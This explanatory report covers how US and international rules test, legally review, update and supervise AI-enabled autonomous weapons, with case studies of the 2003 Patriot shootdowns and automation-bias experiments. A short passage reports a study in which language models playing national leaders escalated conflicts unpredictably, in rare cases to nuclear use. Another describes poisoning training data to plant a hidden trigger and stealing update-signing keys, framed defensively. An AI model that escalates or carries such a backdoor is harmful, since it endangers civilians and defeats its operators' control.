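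The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires all of this for semi-autonomous weapons too. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which nobody designed and which may appear only when parts of the system interact.

Lawyers carry out a separate review. American reviewers ask whether a weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether a specific rule bans it, according to US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate is the difficult question when it uses machine learning. The ICRC (2026) points out that the law prohibits weapons that nobody can reliably direct at specific military objectives, and considers this particularly relevant to weapons whose workings are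 opaque.

A reviewer can also approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could write those limits into the instructions for commanders. The limits depend on test results, so a software update that changes the results can make the limits wrong.

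### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve before fielding.

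For the first approval, the officials review a design and a set of plans. They check, among other things, that the weapon is designed to stay within its commander's intended time and area, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. The second approval requires evidence, including realistic test results and a full legal review. Tests must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Under the directive, the ability to change software is therefore a safety feature, even though each change brings new risks.

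Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only objects, such as missiles, as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers

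Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and officials should document why each one is exempt before development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous drone loses its exemption if an update lets it search for its own targets.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The deputy may waive either stage or both, as Breaking Defense noted when the directive came out. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's rules on testing and legal review, but it has no stated time limit, and the directive doesn't define "urgent". Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service, and to report every year until 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. (These are the 2023 rules,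 which the White House ordered the Pentagon to revise in June 2026.)

### What the directive requires after a change

An approved autonomous weapon must go through both stages of the senior review again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. A broadly worded approval therefore avoids many later reviews and leaves more changes to people at lower levels. For example, if the officials approved a drone for attacks on military vehicles in general, adding a new model of rocket launcher to its targets probably falls within the approval, but it would fall outside an approval limited to tanks in open desert.

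Testing has a lower threshold, because any change made after the first operational tests must undergo "appropriate" testing to show that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers also look for new operating states. A weapon's states might include searching, tracking, attacking and returning. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation can order extra tests of a new or revised state. If an update changes how the weapon moves between states, for example by letting it go from tracking to attacking without waiting for a pilot, the whole system may need another operational test.

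This scheme suits software made of explicit rules. A retrained recognition model can start mistaking buses for rocket launchers without any change to the states or transitions. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of something that changes the operating state and so requires new tests, but the directive's rules on testing don't mention machine learning. They define an operating state loosely, as a variable "reflecting the status of the system", so a programme office could argue that retraining changes the operating state or that it doesn't. The Congressional Research Service's reading is safer, because retraining can change which objects the weapon attacks.

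### When does an update make a new weapon?

The main treaty rule, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, obliges member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are members, but fewer than 20 are known to conduct such reviews, according to a 2019 estimate that Buchan cites. The United States is not a member but reviews weapons as a matter of policy.

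Buchan would apply the legal review required by Article 36 to software such as Lavender and Gospel, Israel's target-listing systems, because "means of warfare" includes equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. American policy covers only weapons and weapon systems, so comparable American software might not get such a review.

Article 36 requires states to review new weapons but does not define "new". A 2006 ICRC guide includes existing weapons whose function has been altered and weapons modified after passing a review. The United Kingdom repeats its review after any change in use or capability, and Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan thinks the treaty requires a new review only after a "material change". By that standard, a program that defends a state's computer networks would need a new review if it were modified to pursue attackers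 into their own networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not.

In its *Rolling text*, a December 2025 draft, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) asks states to review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. In the US Army, according to McKee and Colclough, soldiers void the original legal opinion if they substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects.

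"Material", "significant" and "substantial" leave the difficult cases open. Applying four possible triggers to particular changes shows where they differ:

| What changes | Any change to the weapon | Change of function | New target type or environment | Measured change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers fix the battery display | Review | No review | No review | No review |
| Engineers retrain the model on the same target types | Review | Arguable | No review | Review if the results differ |
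| Engineers lower the recognition threshold | Review | Arguable | No review | Review |
| A commander moves the drone from desert to city | No review | No review | Review | Review only if somebody tests it there |
| The enemy starts moving ammunition in delivery vans | No review | No review | Arguable | Review only if somebody tests it again |

Requiring legal review of every software change would overwhelm lawyers with trivial updates, such as changes to a battery display. It would also miss the cases in the last two rows of the table, where the software stays the same but the circumstances change. Requiring review when a weapon's function changes is an easy rule to describe, but it is hard to apply to a retrained model, which still does the same job. A trigger based on measured behaviour catches the updates most likely to do harm unnoticed. It works best combined with the target-and-environment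 trigger, because nobody can measure how a drone behaves in a city without first deciding to test it there.

If new legal reviews depend on measured changes in a weapon's performance, each software version should be compared with the last one that lawyers reviewed, not just with the one before it. Suppose a review is required only when an update raises the share of civilian vehicles that the weapon wrongly accepts as targets by more than half a percentage point. Ten updates that each add 0.2 points would all avoid review if each were compared only with the previous version, though together they add 2 points.

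The software of a weapon that keeps learning in the field is never final, so before launch reviewers would have to judge everything the weapon might learn before they next see it. If 5,000 drones learn separately, each could become a different weapon. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) uses cyber weapons, whose code also evolves, to consider when AI tools that learn need a new review. The UN draft would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without a person's involvement. The simplest way to do this is to switch off onboard learning and retrain the model at base, where people can test the result.

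### What live trials can prove

Suppose testers send a drone past 300 civilian vehicles and it attacks none of them. A drone with a true failure rate of 1% would have roughly a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300 trials, and one with a higher rate would have an even smaller chance. The testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of trials.

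| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at 10 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 days |
| 1% | 299 | 1 month |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 8 years |

A single failure during testing raises the number of trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a weapon's failure rate is below 1% from 299 to about 473. Weapons that meet this standard will sometimes fail the test by chance. A drone with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 trials.

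Suppose engineers release a new version every week and each release resets the count of trials. Ten trials a day give 70 a week, which can rule out only failure rates above about 4%. Showing that each version is below 0.1% would take nearly 430 flawless trials a day, so live trials alone cannot prove that weekly releases are that safe. For a large force, 0.1% is not an especially demanding standard. If 5,000 drones each examine one civilian vehicle, it allows five wrong attacks, and a 1% standard allows 50.

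The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble combat. If testers run 30 scenes ten times each, and the drone always does the same thing in the same scene, they have in effect run 30 trials and can rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Buchan adds that a good record at distinguishing soldiers from civilians may be "more luck than judgement" if there is no technical explanation for it. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" but gives no acceptable failure rate, leaving officials to set thresholds.

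Some software updates do not justify resetting the count of trials to zero. If engineers change only the battery display, earlier trials of the recognition model are still good evidence. If they retrain the model, those trials support the new version only to the extent that someone can show it behaves like the old one.

### Simulation, regression tests, staged release and monitoring

The directive calls for testers to use automated tools such as modelling and simulation "whenever feasible" when they check changed software. Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but no number of trials will reveal failures caused by conditions the simulator leaves out. A computer might run 100,000 encounters overnight, and if the drone failed in none of them, testers could rule out failure rates above 0.003% in the simulated world. But suppose 1% of real encounters involve something the simulator omits,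 such as mud on the lens, and the drone fails in half of those. The real failure rate is then at least 0.5%, more than 160 times the simulated limit.

A regression test runs the old and new versions on the same stored images to check that an update has not broken something that used to work. Suppose the old version wrongly accepts 50 of 10,000 civilian vehicles and the new one 40. The new version may have corrected 25 old mistakes and introduced 15 new ones, with all 15 involving school buses. Testers should therefore look at every image on which the versions disagree, as well as the totals. Stored images show past enemies and past roads, so the test can't show how the new version will perform on different ones. Developers who run the same test every week will also tend to tune their models to it, so testers need some images that the developers never see.

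In a staged release, a few drones get the new version first, and their pilots approve every target. If 50 drones each examine 20 civilian vehicles in a week, the trial includes 1,000 encounters in real conditions. It would almost certainly expose a version that wrongly accepts 0.5% of civilian vehicles as targets. It could miss an error that affects only ambulances, because if one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, there is a 37% chance that the 50 drones never encounter one. The trial will also under-represent jammed areas, where drones would most often act alone, because pilots need working links to approve targets.

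A variation is to run the new model in the background while the old one controls the drone, and compare their choices afterwards. The new model's mistakes hurt nobody, but running two models on a small processor roughly halves the number of images each can process, which may change the results.

Monitoring continues after release. Before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon, the directive requires a system for detecting changes in the weapon's surroundings, input data and use that could make it fail. The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction on software also requires continuous monitoring of how AI performs against its benchmarks, as Harper reports. Users of most software complain when something goes wrong, but an attack drone rarely leaves records behind, and its unit may misreport what it hit. Someone therefore has to check a sample of strikes independently, and even then monitoring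 detects a dangerous version only after it has been in use.

### Attacks on updates and training data

An enemy who can alter an update can defeat the drones without jamming them or shooting them down. Buchan warns that hackers could reprogram a weapon during development or after deployment, for instance to attack civilians instead of soldiers. The directive lists cyber-attacks and supply chain infiltration among the causes of failure, and requires repeated cyber tests and protection against tampering.

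The standard protection against tampering is a digital signature. The developer signs each update with a secret key, and the drone installs it only if the signature is valid. A valid signature shows that the file came from someone with the key and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. Someone who steals the key can sign any file, and an honest developer can unknowingly sign a model whose training data an enemy has corrupted.

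Poisoned training data is hard to catch by testing. An enemy might plant images that teach a model to ignore any tank with a certain painted mark. The model would behave normally on every test image without the mark, so 3,000 trials without it could miss the problem. Developers can reduce the risk by recording where each image came from, and by retraining without a doubtful source to see whether the model's behaviour changes. If they later discover poisoned data, those records also show which released versions used it.

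### Undoing a bad release

If a release fails, units can quickly go back to the previous version only if they have kept a copy and it still works with the current maps, sensors and other software. An attacker may try to reinstall an old version with a known flaw, so designers often make devices refuse older software, which also blocks legitimate rollbacks. The developer can solve this by signing the old version again as a new release, after fixing the flaw or checking that it doesn't matter.

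Engineers may also have replaced the previous version because the enemy had learned to fool it. In that case it is safer to roll back to a simpler mode, in which the drone still navigates and follows targets but a pilot must choose them. Where there is no link to a pilot, commanders can ground the drones. Neither measure helps with drones already in flight and out of contact, which continue with the faulty version until they land, crash or attack.

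### Fast approval or delay

McKee and Colclough argue for faster legal review with an example from a 2025 symposium. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the attacker's sensors stop recognising the tanks. Software engineers might be able to fix this in hours, but the Army's central legal office has to review every substantial change, and the two officers call that office a single point of failure. They suggest letting legal advisers in units write preliminary reviews, letting regional headquarters approve modifications to systems the central office has already reviewed, and setting up a fast-track board for urgent cases.

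Delaying an update can harm civilians as well as soldiers, because the outdated model keeps misidentifying targets in the meantime. Suppose drones examine 1,000 civilian vehicles a week and the old model wrongly identifies 2% as targets, causing 20 wrong attacks. An update should reduce this to 0.5%, or 5 wrong attacks, so each week of delay leads to 15 more. But if the update is faulty, suppose it would wrongly identify 20%, or 200 vehicles. Releasing it without checks is then worse than keeping the old model if the chance of a fault is more than about 8%. At 10%, the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 200 = 24.5 a week, compared with 20 for the old model.

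If the old model makes too many mistakes, the commander can use neither version and stop letting drones select targets until the new one passes its tests. The force will miss opportunities to attack, and troops who needed the support will sometimes die, but the danger of the old model does not make an untested one acceptable.

The tyre example also involves the riskier kind of correction, which widens what the weapon may attack. The old model misses tanks, and the update makes it accept vehicles it used to reject, which might include a lorry delivering tyres to a garage. Updates that only narrow what a weapon may attack could usually have a faster route to approval.

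Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers always have the technical knowledge to review AI weapons in the field, or access to experts who do. This is a serious objection to McKee and Colclough's first suggestion, but a weaker one to their second. The central office could decide in advance which tests every update must pass and how much each error rate may change, so a regional headquarters would only have to run the tests and compare the results with those limits. An update for tanks with tyres could pass within a day or two if the tests already included lorries with unusual loads. If they didn't, somebody would have to collect the images first, even if the request was urgent.

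## Human supervision of many fast weapons

Tests and reviews before launch can't catch every mistake, so armed forces also rely on a person who can veto an attack. The veto is useful only if that person has time to look at the target and enough information to notice that something is wrong. A supervisor in charge of many weapons may not have time to check each target.

### How a queue builds up

Suppose one supervisor oversees 40 loitering munitions, and each proposes an attack every ten minutes on average. That makes four proposals a minute. If each review takes 15 seconds, reviews fill every minute, and the supervisor has no time to rest, call a headquarters or check a proposal again.

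Even this works only if proposals arrive exactly 15 seconds apart. Real proposals come in bunches, for example when several munitions find the same column of vehicles, and the supervisor can't use a quiet minute to review proposals that haven't arrived. If proposals arrive at random at the same average rate, an average of about 12 will be waiting after an hour and about 25 after four hours.

Supervisors with fewer weapons also keep targets waiting. With random arrivals and reviews of a fixed length, the average wait before a review begins is:

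review time × u ÷ (2 × (1 − u))

Here u is the share of the time that the supervisor is busy.

| Weapons | Proposals per minute | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 50% | 7.5 seconds |
| 30 | 3 | 75% | 22.5 seconds |
| 36 | 3.6 | 90% | 67.5 seconds |
| 40 | 4 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 50 | 5 | 100% | Keeps growing, by 60 proposals an hour |

Increasing the number of weapons from 30 to 36 triples the wait for human review. In 67.5 seconds, a truck travelling at 60 km/h covers more than 1.1 km, so the scene may have changed by the time anyone looks at it.

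The effect of a queue depends on what a weapon does when the supervisor hasn't yet reviewed its proposed attack. If it needs approval, it waits, and the force misses some chances to attack. If it attacks unless somebody vetoes the proposal within, say, 20 seconds, then any attack that an overloaded supervisor doesn't reach in time goes ahead. With 50 weapons, at least 60 attacks an hour would go ahead without review, although the force could still truthfully say that it had a human on the loop.

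A force can shorten the queue in several ways, all of which have a cost. The table applies them to the 40 munitions.

| Remedy | Supervisor's time busy | What the force gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second supervisor | 50% each | Much of the saving in people |
| Cut reviews to 7.5 seconds | 50% | Time to check a map or earlier footage |
| Approve targets in groups of five, at 30 seconds a group | 40% | A separate judgement about each target |
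| Let the machine attack high-scoring targets and refer one in four | 25% | A human check on the machine's confident mistakes |

Adding supervisors keeps the most human judgement, but staffing two desks around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes six people. Approving targets in groups leaves six seconds per target, and if each proposal has a 5% chance of being wrong, a group of five has a 23% chance of containing at least one mistake. Delegating the high-scoring targets saves the most time, but if the software misclassified an inflatable tank as a real one and gave it a high score, the supervisor would never review it.

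Shorter reviews are probably the most tempting remedy, because they need no extra resources and nobody has to announce them. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exemptions for time-critical defences and waivers for commanders. It argues that people need about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Part of the evidence is a laboratory study in which drivers in automated cars had to grasp the traffic around them, and deciding whether a van is carrying ammunition may well take longer.

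A five-second rule would also guarantee only that the weapon waits. If ten proposals arrive together, their waiting periods run at the same time, and the supervisor has an average of half a second for each. The rule would need to limit how many proposals one person may receive. ARI describes the delay as a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee of it.

Fighter pilots who direct uncrewed aircraft have even less attention to spare. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot choosing quickly from a drone's list of targets might not notice that the list wrongly includes a civilian aircraft.

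### The Patriot losses of 2003

Supervisors can also fail with only one target to consider. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic friend-or-foe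 query, got no reply, and fired in self-defence.

The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British inquiry. ARI puts the time at less than ten seconds, but the inquiry's figure is more reliable because it had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes, but this covers the time from the classification to the missile's impact.

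The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, but they could have been limited to the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery had no codes for a second friend-or-foe mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the airspace.

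The Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement and their training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also found that the crew had acted within the rules, in "perceived self-defense".

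Commanders then tried to put a person back in control. They left Patriot in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes what happened next in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

On 2 April, radar interference caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. Such false tracks can occur when several Patriot radars close together follow the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker, searching for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew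 for certain what they had hit.

Central Command concluded that two batteries had misidentified the aircraft and that soldiers had violated launch procedures (NBC News, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*). The public summary took more than 20 months to appear but gave no more detail (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and a case of hindsight bias, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

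The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, put more of the blame on the system. Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, so its operation was largely automatic. In Iraq it faced nine enemy ballistic missiles amid 41,000 coalition flights. The Board estimated that the Patriot units, about 60 in all, had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. With two million chances, an error rate of one in a million would still produce two mistakes.

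The Board also found that the encrypted friend-or-foe system performed very poorly. It had done so in many exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the problem to the 1980s, when the contractor began modernising Patriot's software. Engineers left testing with operators until the end, when it was too late to change the basic design.

Hawley and the Board have the stronger argument. The tactical director's order could mean either "prepare" or "fire", depending on a setting at another unit. A reprimand would not have removed that ambiguity, so the next person could have made the same mistake.

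Estimates of Patriot's error rate depend on how incidents are counted. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, but in one of them an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. Hawley counts two mistaken shots out of 11, or 18%.

After the second loss, the Air Force restored human control by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. Before the order, Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, at least eight of them successfully. Hawley still supports a high level of automation against a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive at once.

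The Army has since taught crews to question Patriot's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Hawley also doubts that any amount of training can make people reliable at watching a screen for hours and then intervening within a minute.

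Friendly fire in crowded airspace has continued. Laird's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* reports that Kuwaiti air defence operators mistook three American F-15Es for Iranian threats and shot them down during the 2026 campaign against Iran. All six crew members survived. It is unclear whether a Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti jet fired (New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*), so the case is weak evidence about automation.

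### Do people defer to machines or correct them?

The Patriot crews accepted the machine's output, as people with automation bias tend to do. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's good recommendations.

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Its Aegis system had supplied accurate data showing the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Ding's account suggests that the crew misread the data rather than distrusted it, although the incident is sometimes cited as an example of algorithm aversion. The display did not show how fast the altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings and calculate the change themselves, within about four minutes. One engineer had argued in the 1970s for an indicator showing this rate.

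*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on military automation bias, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they completed ten test rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft and some features were hidden.

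In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The advice came at random from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described this source as either extensively tested or still in training. Whether the advice was right or wrong was also random.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. The estimated chance of switching to follow the AI was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round right switched on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

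Switching measures reliance, though, and not necessarily bias. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The advice also sometimes corrected their mistakes.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who had also been to university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%.

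Those figures appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in training, while civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

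The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice 44.4% of the time and civilians 45.1%. This seems a poor measure of distrust, because the number of rounds counted suggests that it includes cases where people kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports another pair of experiments, which found much more deference. Participants made simulated decisions about whether to kill and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random and cut their accuracy by about 20%. But they were less willing to reverse their answer if they had identified someone as a civilian rather than an enemy, and less willing to reverse correct answers than incorrect ones. People may therefore be more likely to resist a machine that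 urges them to kill than one that urges them to hold fire.

The experiments suggest that people often correct machines when they can check the answer themselves, and that training probably helps. They don't show that West Point's training caused the difference between the cadets and the civilians, since the cadets were also better at the task and the civilians had taken part three years earlier. The cadets also made their own judgment before they heard the AI's, whereas the Patriot crew started with the machine's answer on the screen and had no independent view of the aircraft.

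Supervisors of many weapons would be in a position closer to the Patriot crew's. No participant in these experiments had 12 more aircraft waiting, or had watched a machine be right for eight hours. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The better the software gets, then, the less a supervisor may notice the remaining mistakes. (They also think that early reports of reviews lasting seconds for Israel's Lavender system were probably wrong.)

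A force could copy the useful part of the experiments by having supervisors identify some targets before the software's label appears. It could also insert false proposals during training and measure how many each supervisor catches. Both take time that an overloaded supervisor doesn't have.

Even a careful person with several sources can be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. Ramos authorised the shot, which wounded two American soldiers. Ramos opposes letting machines make such decisions, but thinks software that flags contradictions might have helped.

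### When both sides' weapons react to each other

If both sides have autonomous weapons, the weapons may respond to each other before either headquarters understands what is happening.

Suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed boats, and each has authorised its boats only to return fire. One boat's radar produces a false track, and the boat fires at it. The shell lands near an enemy boat, which fires back. If each shot brings a reply within five seconds, and the first report takes three minutes to reach a headquarters, the boats will have exchanged about 36 shots by then. Both navies gave defensive orders, and neither could have tested its software against the other's, because both keep their software secret.

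A small version of this happened in Iraq between two units on the same side. Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody died, and the exchange ended there, partly because a person was flying the aircraft and both units answered to the same coalition command, which two hostile forces would not share.

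*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a wargame at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which people played out a future crisis in East Asia. Both sides had autonomous forces, and the speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Some players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to show resolve. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

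A government that gives its weapons more freedom as a warning also removes the people who could respond if the other side backs down. The game is good evidence that this can happen, because experienced players chose to do it for reasons that made sense to them.

A wargame can't show how likely its outcome is. The designers decided how the machines would behave and how fast they would act, and another group of players might have made different choices. The players' lives were not at risk, which may have made them bolder than they would be in a real crisis.

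Computer simulations are easier to repeat. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had AI language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Repeated runs allowed the researchers to count how often each model escalated. But the counts apply to those models, which newer ones have since replaced, and to the instructions they received. The models were also making decisions for governments, so the results are weak evidence of how a boat programmed to return fire would behave.

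The danger to the two navies follows from the reaction times, so it doesn't depend on either study. Commanders can reduce it with the kinds of limits they set for other missions. They could let a boat fire only at the vessel that attacked it, limit it to three shots, and then make it withdraw until a person has reviewed the exchange. In the strait, two such boats would stop after six shots, about half a minute into the exchange. An enemy that learned of the limit could provoke three shots and then attack freely, so a navy that adopts the limit may lose some boats to avoid starting a war by accident.

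## National policies and treaty talks on how far to delegate

Defence ministries decide in policy and doctrine what commanders may delegate to machines. A navy that lets its boats return fire by themselves, for example, is using a permission granted long before the boats left port. Legislatures can overrule the ministries, and a treaty can bind both. In the United States, much of this depends on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09.

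### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment changes with the setting.

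Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that the phrase requires a person to approve each attack. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, explains that it deliberately omits the words "human in the loop". The directive calls for an informed human decision before the use of force. That decision can come from the commander who authorises a mission as well as from the operator who launches a weapon.

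Horowitz's examples show how widely the phrase can apply. When a ship's crew switches its Phalanx gun to automatic, a commander has authorised the gun's use and an operator has judged that there are too many missiles to handle by hand. With a future air-to-air missile that finds its own target in jammed airspace, a commander and an operator would still make decisions, but nobody could override the missile after launch. Horowitz also imagines a later version of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft that has permission to hunt enemy bombers and fires at them itself. Only the commander who approved the mission, perhaps hours before any bomber appeared, would have exercised judgement over the attack.

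Horowitz thinks all of these could meet the standard. An autonomous tank would need much closer oversight, because it would face more varied situations and targets. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to rely on when the battlefield is "cleaner". This is sensible, since bombers rarely have civilians aboard, but the directive contains no such rule. An official who judged a busy road clean enough would still have to satisfy the testers and lawyers, but would not be breaking any explicit rule about how much human judgement an attack needs.

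The wording is also a rule about design, which makes it weaker than it sounds. It requires engineers to make judgement possible, but no clause requires a person to look at the target. Other clauses require the armed services to certify that operators are trained to exercise that judgement, and anyone who authorises or operates the weapon to act with "appropriate care".

Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy differently. One told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such statement. The official may have meant that a person always authorises the operation, which is how Horowitz would defend the remark, but most people will take "in the loop" to mean that somebody approves each shot. Horowitz would drop the phrase for this reason, except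 for nuclear weapons, where American policy in 2022 did promise a human in the loop.

Human Rights Watch points out that the directive also does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

### Trump's order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Horowitz says the Pentagon previously had to review it only once a decade, as with its other directives. The order is part of National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), in which the White House also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and for keeping AI systems reliable and controllable.

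NSPM-11 doesn't mention the human-judgment standard, so the Pentagon could arguably keep, tighten or drop it and still comply. The memorandum does require AI systems to be controllable. Nobody can correct a munition in flight once it has lost its link, but the weapon would still meet this requirement if correcting the software before the next mission is enough.

A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the short deadline in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He worried mainly that hastily fielded weapons could kill American troops, allies or local civilians, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such incidents. For example, a state that wanted American aircraft out of a neighbouring country could try to trick an American drone into attacking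 a local bus, which would be easier than attacking the air base.

Gallego asked Hegseth six sets of questions, including whether the Pentagon had studied this danger and whether it briefs allies on autonomous weapons it keeps in or moves through their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon body, had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. The letter requested answers by 26 June. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS spoke to Gallego the week after the letter.

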